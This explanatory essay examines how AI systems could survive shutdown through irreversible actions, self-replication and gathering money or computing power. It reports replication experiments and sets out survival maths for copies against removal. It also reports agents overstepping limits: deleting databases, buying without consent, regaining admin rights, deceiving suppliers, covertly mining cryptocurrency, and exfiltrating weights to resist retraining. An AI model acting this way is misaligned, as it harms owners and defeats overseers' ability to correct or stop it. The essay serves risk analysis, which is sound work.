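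Suppose a town can clear a forest for farming this year or wait and decide next year. Farming earns 2 units this year and 6 over all later years. The forest earns nothing this year. Next year scientists will find out whether the forest protects the town's water supply. If it does, keeping it is worth 12 units; otherwise, keeping it is worth nothing. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the forest's expected value is 6 units.

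The town earns the most on average if it waits for the scientists and then chooses. Half the time it keeps a forest worth 12 units, and half the time it clears the land and earns 6, for an average of 9. Clearing now earns 2 + 6 = 8 units, and keeping the forest for good earns 6 on average, so clearing looks better only if the town ignores what it will learn. Waiting costs the town 2 units of income this year and gains it 3 units on average from a better-informed choice. Economists call those 3 units the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

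How much caution makes sense depends on the cost of reversal. If the town could regrow the forest instantly for free, it should clear the land now and regrow the forest if the scientists find that it matters, for an average of 11 units. If regrowing costs *c* units, clearing now is worth 11 − *c*/2, so waiting is better once *c* exceeds 4. If *c* is between 4 and 6, the town could still repair its mistake, but it does better to wait. If *c* is more than 6, the town would never regrow the forest, even if it turned out to be valuable, so clearing is irreversible in practice.

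Waiting is not always best. If the chance that the forest matters were below one in three, the town should clear it at once. Waiting gains nothing if no new information is coming, and it can itself cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before the doctors finish their tests.

People who use AI agents face the same kind of choice in small matters. Stix and colleagues give the example of an agent that tidies an inbox and can archive emails instead of deleting them. Archiving uses a little storage, but the owner can still recover a message that turns out to be important. An agent that deletes emails without approval makes the choice for the owner before the owner knows whether they were safe to delete.

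### Repairs that get harder with time

Longer plans and longer periods unattended can make reversible harm irreversible, partly because backups expire. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If a customer uses all three schedules and an agent begins to corrupt the customer's records without deleting them, every backup made before the corruption began will have expired after 89 days.

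| People notice after | Newest clean backup | Work lost by restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Daily | 3 to 4 days |
| 15 days | Weekly | 15 to 22 days |
| 50 days | Monthly | 50 to 80 days |
| 90 days | None | No clean copy to restore |

An owner who checks the records once a quarter could find that every clean copy is gone. Even before then, restoring a backup loses more work as time passes, because it also erases the good work people have done since the backup was made. A company can avoid the outcome in the last row by paying to keep some copies longer, but it cannot so easily avoid losing that work.

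Later changes also depend on earlier ones. If an agent enters a wrong price, someone can correct it the next day. After three months, the price may have gone into hundreds of invoices, a tax return and a loan application. Restoring the company's database does not correct the copies at the tax office and the bank.

People adapt as well. In the first week after the buying agent dropped a supplier, the owner could probably have won it back with a phone call. After a year, the supplier may have sold its capacity to a competitor or closed its workshop. An owner who has come to depend on an AI system may also no longer have the staff to do its work by hand.

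### Harm done in seconds

Many irreversible harms can happen quickly and without a long plan. An agent can send private records to the wrong address in one step, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. A daily review would be no better than a yearly one at preventing either harm.

People have time to correct slow harm. If an agent spoils one customer relationship a week, a manager who notices after a month can still save most of the relationships. Many slow harms also consist of small steps that someone could reverse if they caught them soon enough. So some long-running failures will probably do less permanent damage than a single bad command.

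But people can correct slow harm only while they recognise it as harm. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", because it may be hard to say when people lost control, and the damage may appear only later.

A long planning horizon is therefore not necessary for irreversible harm, nor is it sufficient. An agent could manage a pension for thirty years and hold only investments that the pension's owner can sell on any working day, so the owner could abandon the plan at little cost.

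A longer horizon can make an agent more careful. An agent that deletes data to clear an error message might keep the data if it considered that they will be needed next month. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning applies to the agent's choices too, since an agent that expects to learn more has reason to keep its options open. This protects people only to the extent that keeping the agent's options open also keeps theirs open. A misaligned agent may achieve more of its own goals if its owner cannot reverse its actions, in which case a ten-year contract or a deleted backup protects its plan. The published accounts of the database deletions give no sign that any of the agents had such a motive.

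A longer planning horizon mainly gives reversible harm more opportunity to become permanent, because the plan may look successful while backups expire and other people build on its results. Greater autonomy adds to this by lengthening the time between checks, but it more directly affects harm done in seconds, because a human can prevent harm from an irreversible, nearly instant action only by refusing approval beforehand.

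That check fails if the agent decides when to ask. OpenAI trained its agent Operator to get the user's consent before irreversible actions such as purchases. Stix and colleagues cite a case where a user asked Operator only to find the cheapest option, and it bought the goods without the user's consent.

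## Self-replication: when stopping one copy is not enough

A developer cannot recall model weights once other people have them. The same would be true if an AI system copied its own weights to someone else's machine and started running there, but that copy would also be acting. Shutting down the original program would then stop only part of the system.

### What a working copy needs

A working copy needs model weights, a machine that can run them, software, and instructions for what to do once it starts. The software includes a program that runs the model and a *harness*, which lets the model use tools. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, also require the copy to be separate, meaning that it keeps working if the original stops.

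Hardware is often the hardest requirement to meet. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B model, whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes. It ran on two H100 data-centre graphics processors, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. A smaller Qwen model needed only one older processor, at $1 to $2 an hour.

The largest commercial models need far more. Some may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). At roughly one byte per parameter, as in the Qwen model, just holding the weights would take more than 60 H100s.

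Some systems multiply without making a separate copy, which makes them much easier to stop.

| What the system starts | What it depends on | Who could stop every copy at once |
|---|---|---|
| More instances on its developer's machines | The developer's servers | The developer |
| Its harness and instructions on another machine, using a model over the internet | The company that provides the model | That company, if it can tell which accounts to block |
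| A full copy, including the weights | The machine it runs on | Possibly nobody |

The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July 2026 belong in the first row. None of them copied any weights, and they stopped when OpenAI stopped the tests. Pan and colleagues mainly tested models that anyone can download because of the case in the second row. They point out that if a system built on OpenAI's o1 copied everything except the model, both the original and the copy would stop when OpenAI shut down its server.

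### Copying against removal

Suppose each full copy makes new ones at an average rate *b*, and people remove each copy at an average rate *d*. Let *q* be the chance that the line starting from a single copy eventually dies out. The next thing to happen to that copy is either removal, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or copying, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). After copying there are two lines, and both have to die out, so

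*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + [*b*/(*b* + *d*)] × *q*²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and *d*/*b*. If *d* is at least *b*, the probability that the copies die out is 1. Otherwise, it is *d*/*b* for one copy and (*d*/*b*)ⁿ for *n* copies, because all *n* lines have to die out.

| Removal rate compared with copying rate | Chance of dying out from 1 copy | From 10 copies | From 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
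| Half | 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Equal or higher | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a copy makes new copies at rate *b* and people remove it at rate *d*, it makes *b*/*d* new copies on average before it is removed. If that number is more than one, people have a good chance of removing them all only while there are few copies. They can still succeed later, but they have to raise the removal rate or lower the copying rate.

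This makes it important how long the system runs unattended. If the number of copies doubles every three days, one copy becomes about five after a week and about 1,000 after a month. If people then remove copies at half the rate at which new ones appear, they have a 3% chance of eliminating them all if they start after a week, and practically no chance if they start after a month.

A late start is costly even if people remove copies faster than new ones appear. If each copy does *h* units of harm per day, the expected harm from the moment removal begins is

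*h* × *n*/(*d* − *b*)

Suppose people remove each copy after five days on average, so *d* is 0.2 per day. A copy that never replicates does five days' worth of harm. If each copy makes a new one every ten days, *b* is 0.1, and the original and its descendants together do ten days' worth. If *b* is 0.19, they do 100 days' worth, although they are still certain to die out. In every case, starting with 100 times as many copies causes 100 times as much harm.

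By premise 2, a system with a longer planning horizon also has more to gain from a spare copy. This affects whether it would try to copy itself, which the formula does not cover because it starts from copies that already exist.

### When one action removes many copies

In the model, each copy survives or disappears independently of the others, which is often false in practice. Ten copies on one cloud provider's servers may all disappear if the provider closes the account. If there is a 20% chance of losing them all this way, the chance that all ten die out is at least 20%, not the 0.1% the model gives. Spreading to more machines protects the copies only if no single software patch, password change or company decision affects most of them.

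The assumption can also fail in the copies' favour, because some machines are much harder to clean than others. Suppose each copy makes a new one every ten days, and lasts five days on nine machines out of ten but 100 days on the tenth, which nobody looks after. A copy on a well-kept machine makes half a new copy on average before it is removed, while a copy on a neglected machine makes ten. The average across all machines is 1.45 new copies, so the population can grow even though people clean most machines within a week.

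The Conficker worm shows both effects. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Conficker began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had released a fix for the weakness it used, and infected millions of them. In early 2009 a coalition of companies, researchers and internet authorities began to take control of the web addresses from which the infected machines would fetch instructions. This cut the worm off from its makers, who eventually abandoned it. But *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the coalition stepped in, and that national centres that helped people clean their computers had made no visible difference.

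The coalition could make so many copies of Conficker harmless at once because they all depended on outside instructions. A full copy of an AI system can decide what to do next without contacting anyone, so the same measure might not work against it. However, a large model is harder to hide than Conficker, which was small enough to sit unnoticed on an old office computer. The model occupies an expensive processor that somebody is probably paying for and wants to use.

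### Early tests of replication

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* divided replication into four abilities: obtaining the weights, getting money or computing power, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running out of human control. Its 20 groups of tasks test these abilities separately. In 15 of the groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it had such a chance in nine groups.

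Allowing ten attempts makes a weak ability look stronger. A model that succeeds on 7% of attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten, but a real bank or data centre might not allow that many. No model passed a simulated version of the identity checks that financial companies use, and models also struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the benchmark, concluded that the models they tested were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

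A model that failed an essential part probably could not replicate, but because the institute tested the parts separately, a model that passed every part might still have failed to put them together. Pan and colleagues tested the whole process in March 2025. They gave each of 32 AI systems access to a second environment, told it to replicate itself but not how, and let it make ten attempts. An attempt succeeded if the copy was running and answered requests. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% of attempts at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion.

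The smallest model that succeeded could run on a personal computer. But Pan and colleagues had already given the systems access to the place where the copy would run, and nobody was trying to stop the systems from replicating. *RepliBench* included harder tasks, such as getting model weights past security measures, which partly explains why its builders were less alarmed. Later in 2025, *SOCK* reported 26 successes among 40 pairings of a model with a replication task.

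### Palisade's chain of four machines

In May 2026, Air and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Palisade Research, removed some of this help. Their agents had to break into a second machine before putting a copy there. The researchers had deliberately given that machine a weakness and no defences. They counted a run as successful if the copied model answered requests.

| Model | Working copies when the model did not refuse | Share of all runs, including refusals |
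|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
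| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can break into an easy target and set up a model there. It does not show that Opus 4.6 could escape. But a capable system might start a less capable one that keeps running after the developer switches off the capable one.

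Refusals reduce the probability of a failure more than its severity. GPT-5.4 refused in over half of its runs, which makes replication less likely. Refusals offer less protection with downloadable models, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Air and colleagues also found that rewording the request was sometimes enough to avoid a refusal.

In a separate experiment, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the copy in Finland made one in India. Each machine had a different weakness, and no human intervened. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment, though the last copy was ready to continue.

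Such a chain is not yet routine. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had one attempt, only about one chain in 1,000 would complete all three steps. But copies can retry, and one success is enough to continue the chain.

Palisade also built a simulator that applies its measured speeds and success rates to an unlimited supply of equally easy targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulator produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours with Opus 4.6's figures. That is one doubling roughly every 53 minutes. Palisade calls the result an upper limit because real agents would have to find suitable machines and get past working defences.

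### A worm that chooses its own approach

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes tests of a worm whose copies had to find their own targets on a larger network. The worm used a downloadable model that fits on one graphics processor. It ran 15 times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. By the end of a run, it had working copies on an average of 20.4 machines.

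An ordinary worm exploits weaknesses that its makers chose in advance, so fixing those weaknesses is enough to stop it. Guan and colleagues' worm worked out a different approach for each machine, so a single fix blocked only some of its routes. It also exploited weaknesses that became public after its model's training had ended. One action by defenders would therefore remove fewer copies of this worm than of an ordinary one, which makes the independence assumption more realistic.

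But the copies did depend on one another for computing power. Most machines were too weak to run the model, so the copies on them sent their queries to infected machines that had a graphics processor. Defenders who found one of those processors could cut off the copies that relied on it, at least until those copies found another.

The number of copies also grew roughly linearly at first and then more slowly, rather than continuing to double, and the worm took about five days to reach half of the network. In the terms of the model, *b* fell as the copies multiplied, partly because the machines that were easy to infect ran out, as they eventually would on any real network.

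Guan and colleagues made the test easier for the worm. Every machine had at least one weakness, all the machines could reach one another, and none ran antivirus or other active defences. They also gave the worm special tools for installing its copies. But they left out any attempt to hide the worm, which real attackers would probably add.

### From data centres to television boxes

On 12 October 2026, two Anthropic researchers, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman, reported testing whether small models could spread without data-centre hardware. They ran a 26-billion-parameter Google model on 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, so each held a piece.

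The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) would take about 43 minutes. A copy spread over 15 boxes is also easier to break than a copy on one machine, because losing any one box stops the model unless a spare of the piece it held is stored elsewhere. If each box has a 1% chance of being unplugged on a given day, there is a 14% chance that at least one of the 15 will be.

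Zhou and Freeman also built a network of eight cloud machines that behaved like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only downloadable model they tested that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) adds that stronger models also succeeded, and that Anthropic had removed some security steps.

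Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence. Their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimated that a small model would catch up with GLM-5.2 before 2027 if small models kept improving at their past rate. They expected the number of infected devices to double every few days.

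Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the test did not show self-replication. Nolan reports that he objected that Anthropic's software had started the AI programs, that the programs had orders to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The missing login is a serious flaw, and Anthropic treats the success rate as an upper limit because of it. The orders to spread matter less, because the test was meant to measure ability.

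The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. The copies were not separate by Pan and colleagues' definition, and switching off that server would have stopped the spread. The experiment therefore does not yet show the situation Anthropic warns about, in which there is no central point to switch off.

### Could people remove every copy?

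Some AI safety researchers think that agents about as capable as humans could survive a concerted effort to remove them. The agents might operate in dozens or hundreds of groups that use different hosts and security methods, so that finding one group would reveal little about the others. Governments have often struggled to eliminate hacker networks and insurgent groups organised this way. Nobody keeps track of all the world's graphics processors, and a few countries with lax rules could be enough for the agents to survive. Palisade makes the related point that investigators would have needed cooperation from four countries to deal with its chain of four machines.

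People who make this argument do not necessarily expect disaster. Agents in hiding would probably control a small share of the world's computing power, and companies with far more of it could develop better systems. An agent that can survive may also be unable to do much damage.

Some people doubt that the test results apply much to the real world. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the consultant Jeff Watkins describes Palisade's result as a series of fairly standard intrusion steps. He thinks the most powerful models currently need too many resources to replicate, and he worries more about criminals who use AI agents. Moving a file larger than 100 gigabytes through a closely watched company network would also attract attention.

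Air and colleagues concede that their targets were easy, but they dispute how much the large files would help defenders. Companies that work with AI routinely move such files, and the agents used several methods to transfer them. Air and colleagues also report that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, while the agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy.

Suppose that people remove each copy ten days after it starts. The number of copies then holds steady if each one makes one new copy in that time. Making a copy takes an hour at most, so whether the number grows depends almost entirely on how long it takes to find a machine that is reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough. The copies increase if the search takes a week and die out if it takes a month. Air and colleagues think that this search is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory,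 but they did not test it. Guan and colleagues' worm did search for targets, but on a network where every machine was vulnerable.

The case for survival therefore depends on agents finding new hosts faster than they lose old ones, and staying independent enough that no single action removes most of them. It also depends on some hosts remaining out of reach, as Conficker's were. People might also not try as hard to remove the agents as the argument assumes. Conficker survived partly because it had become harmless and few people had a strong reason to finish removing it, so its survival is only weak evidence that something dangerous would survive a concerted effort.

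The sceptics' case depends on capable models continuing to need scarce hardware. This is convincing for a model that needs more than 60 data-centre processors, but much less so for Qwen3.6-27B, which matched GPT-5.4 in Palisade's test while running on one. Copies could also rent hardware if they had the money. A small model is less capable, so the copies that are hardest to remove may also do the least harm each day.

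Better defences could change the outcome even if no machine is perfectly secure. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into sections, verifying every request for access, and using AI to find weaknesses before a worm does. These measures reduce *b*, and faster detection raises *d*. Their worm took days to spread because the model had to reason at length about each target, which gives defenders more time than a fast ordinary worm would. Faster hardware and better models will shorten that time. Defenders will have those models too, but they will still have to install fixes on machines whose owners may not be paying attention.

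These tests provide little evidence about whether systems would copy themselves unprompted. Pan and colleagues saw some systems do so after the systems discovered that people intended to shut them down. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents describing how its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% otherwise. But the UK institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations by the end of 2025, even though success at its replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Such findings bear only on how likely a shutdown is to fail, and a person who deliberately releases a self-copying system can cause the same harm.

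Ordinary worms suggest how widely the harm from self-replication can vary. Conficker was still on a million computers after six years, but those infections did little. Guan and colleagues note that NotPetya, a worm that spread in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage. That is about seven times Stix and colleagues' threshold for a bounded loss of control, and NotPetya did not have to survive for years to cause it. Anthropic's advice covers both kinds of case. It recommends making devices harder to infect, and ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) also quotes its advice to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

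## Resource acquisition: how money, computing power and access help a system keep running

Renting a processor to run a copy of an AI system costs money. If nobody pays the bill, the provider will switch the copy off, even without knowing what it is. A system with money or stolen access can therefore outlast an equally capable system that has neither.

A system might gather resources because they help with many different goals. These resources can make a failed shutdown worse by speeding up the harm, replacing what people switch off, or giving other people a reason to keep the system running.

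### What each resource adds

Money mainly lets a system replace what people have switched off. Suppose a copy of the manufacturer's purchasing agent were running elsewhere and could draw on an account that the owner didn't know about. It could rent a new server each time someone shut down the old one, so the owner would have to find the account as well as the copy.

More computing power mainly speeds up harm, because more copies of the system can work at once. Suppose people take 30 days to stop a system whose daily harm is proportional to its computing power. If the system doubles its computing power after 10 days, it does as much harm in those 30 days as it would have in 50 days at the original rate.

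Access rights can speed up harm and undo a shutdown. An agent with an administrator's password can damage a whole company's records instead of one employee's. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents regained administrator rights with keys that earlier agents had left behind. People who stop a system therefore also have to revoke every password and key it has held.

Influence gives other people a reason to keep the system running. If a system pays commission to a hundred resellers, they lose income when someone switches it off, so they may argue for a delay without knowing that it is doing harm. TechFeed describes a simulated market in which Claude Opus 5 moved into wholesaling without being told to. It offered competing operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. A competitor that came to rely on those discounts would want Opus 5 to stay in business. But Opus 5 broke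 11 agreements, and a real wholesaler that did the same would soon lose its influence.

People often give agents such resources deliberately. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by having them run businesses, leased a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), Mona received the lease, a budget and full operational authority. Because all of this came with the task, it is not resource acquisition, but a loan that Mona took out in the café's name to rent servers for itself would be.

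### Eight chips for $384 a day

Suppose a copy of the system needs eight chips, each costing $2 an hour. Running it costs 8 × 24 × $2 = $384 a day. The $2 price is illustrative and rather low. Air and colleagues give a price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100 processors, which is $2.50 to $4 each, or $480 to $768 a day for eight.

If the copy has savings of *S* dollars, costs *c* dollars a day and earns *y* dollars a day, it can keep running for

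*S*/(*c* − *y*) days

as long as *c* is greater than *y*. If it earns at least as much as it costs, it can run indefinitely. The table shows how long $10,000 in savings would last.

| Daily cost | No income | $41 a day | $200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $768 (eight chips at $4 an hour) | 13 days | 14 days | 18 days |
| $384 (eight chips at $2) | 26 days | 29 days | 54 days |
| $192 (eight chips at $1) | 52 days | 66 days | Indefinitely |
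| $48 (one chip at $2) | 208 days | About 4 years | Indefinitely |

Extra income keeps the copy running longest when it is already close to covering its costs. If the copy costs $384 a day to run, raising its income from zero to $41 a day adds three days. Raising it from $300 to $350 a day keeps the copy running for 294 days instead of 119.

A copy of an AI system that earns more than it costs to run can pay for others. If it runs on one chip rented for $2 an hour and earns $200 a day, it has $152 left each day, enough to rent chips for three more copies. If those earned as much, the number of copies would grow until they ran out of customers or chips.

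Actual long runs have cost similar amounts. Import AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed a programming task in 14 hours for $251, or about $430 a day. On another task in the same benchmark, a model worked for 19 days with no human involvement at a cost of $2,600, or about $137 a day, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

A copy of an AI system that runs on stolen access and costs $384 a day adds about $11,500 to the victim's monthly bill. A small firm that normally pays $5,000 a month would notice immediately. For a company that pays $5 million a month, the increase is about 0.2%, and the copy might run until someone investigated for another reason.

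### Earning money in a simulation

Early agents could not have supported themselves for long because they lost track of what they were doing. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), models ran a simulated vending machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not work out how to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it sent an emergency email about "unauthorized fees".

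Newer models can keep such a business going for a simulated year. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model $500 and charges it $2 a day for the machine. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with late deliveries and complaints. Its score is the money in its account at the end of the year. The table gives the seven highest scores that Andon Labs had published by late September 2026. The newest three come from *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The table also includes the best downloadable model and Andon Labs' estimate for a strong human strategy, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

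| Player | Balance after a year | Average gain per day |
|---|---|---|
| Strong human strategy (estimate) | $63,000 | $171 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $41 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $29 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $24 |
| GLM-5.2 (downloadable) | $8,314 | $21 |

Renting eight chips at $2 an hour each costs $384 a day, and GPT-6 Astra's $41 a day would cover about a ninth of that. Even the human strategy would cover less than half, because one vending machine's sales are limited. A system that ran ten machines might do better. A model small enough to fit on one chip would need only $48 a day for rent, but it would probably earn less than Astra, so comparing Astra's income with that bill would be wrong.

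A system that pays for a commercial model by the token needs much less money than one that runs its own full copy. Andon Labs says that a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens during the simulated year. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so this output would cost $2,400 to $4,000, or about $7 to $11 a day. Input tokens would add to that, perhaps considerably. An agent could still plausibly cover these costs. But unlike a system with its own copy, it would depend on the company that provides the model, which could cut it off by closing its account.

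The scores partly reflect dishonesty. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Opus 5.5 made up price histories. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented rival bids, and cautions that the model might behave differently in a live business. Real suppliers might sue or refuse to deal with it again.

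A model may also do worse because it detects that it is in a simulation. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) ("AI runs a vending machine for a year; Claude suspects an exam and comes 12th"). The model recalled details of the paper about the test, and when a supplier went out of business, it treated the closure as something the testers had arranged. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Its score is therefore a poor measure of what it could earn from real customers.

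*AutoVend* (2026) is a harder simulation, in which agents manage a network of machines and pay for every restocking visit. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple rule for deciding what to restock. This suggests that agents are not yet good at such work, although an agent would have matched the rule's results by following it.

### Earning money from real customers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase it used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In the second phase Anthropic gave it newer models and better tools, and made it check prices and delivery times before answering requests. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London.

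Claudius still needed a lot of help. People delivered the goods, filled the shelves and got it out of trouble, such as when it tried to hire a security officer for less than the minimum wage. Anthropic also gave it no way to make payments, so it had to ask a human before every purchase. The shop's profits therefore don't show that Claudius could have kept the business going while hiding from those people.

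When reporters at the Wall Street Journal took over a version of the experiment, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke, according to Futurism. Andon Labs had seven AI-run machines in real offices by August 2025, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives their total sales as more than $14,000, before expenses such as any payments to Andon Labs for restocking. PYMNTS described the Stockholm café as booming, but by September 2026 a shop run by an agent in San Francisco had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

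The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026, comes closest to measuring whether an agent could support itself. Three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece, and after 77 hours all 15 businesses had lost money.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

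Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that these losses don't include computing costs. Fable's sales came to about $44 a day per business, which would not have paid for eight chips even if advertising had been free. Its funeral programmes brought in $338, about half of its revenue, but that business also lost the most, $503. Astra lost the least because it spent little and sold nothing, which a system that needed to pay rent could not do for long.

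Three days is too short to judge a business, since advertising costs money before it brings in regular customers. The agents were also fairly close to selling at a profit. Fable turned 1.7% of its ad clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business.

But Andon Labs had supplied the bank accounts, debit cards and payment services, so the agents didn't have to pass the kind of identity check that no model passed in *RepliBench*. The businesses still faced smaller checks. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, while Neon twice made one up.

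An agent could also sell its labour. Import AI reports that the programming task Opus 4.7 finished for $251 would take a human 2 to 17 weeks. If a customer paid $1,000 for such a job, the agent would earn about four times what it cost to run. Finding that customer would be difficult. The task was to recreate an existing program, and tests could check the result automatically. On more ordinary office work, Hong found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Paid work is therefore most likely to support an agent when the agent can prove to a stranger that its work is correct.

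### Mining cryptocurrency during training

An agent can also take computing power that nobody has offered it. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that an agent called ROME did this during training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including some that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

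The team at first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the traffic came back in several training runs, at irregular times. The team compared the firewall's alerts with its training records and found that the alerts coincided with periods when the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic. It had diverted processors from training to mining and opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone bypass the firewall. None of this was in the agent's instructions or necessary for its tasks.

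Sources disagree about what the incident shows about ROME's goals. Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, wrote that ROME had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help with its tasks. The team reported no such reasoning. They called the mining an "instrumental side effect" of training an agent to use tools, but did not explain what the mining was for. ROME may have been repeating something from the code it had learned from. Axios' headline, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), also goes further than the evidence, because the team did not describe ROME copying itself or running anywhere else.

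The account also gives no amounts, so we can't tell whether the mining would have paid for even one chip, and it doesn't identify who would have received the money. ROME is therefore good evidence that an agent can divert computing power without instructions, but weak evidence that it would do so to keep itself running. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reports that the team stopped the agent. The team initially had no reason to do so because its first explanation was wrong, which shows how such a mistake can lengthen the intervention delay.

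### Computing power inside AI companies

An agent inside an AI company does not need to rent chips, because the company already pays for them, and another $384 a day would add little to its costs. METR examined whether, between 16 February and 16 March 2026, agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could exploit this to start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

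METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The agents were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do than at software projects.

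Such a deployment would have escaped shutdown only for a limited time, and the harm it did would have depended mostly on how soon the company started looking. METR also found that agents often overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, but it knew of none that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This supports the view that current agents take resources more often for their immediate task than for a distant goal.

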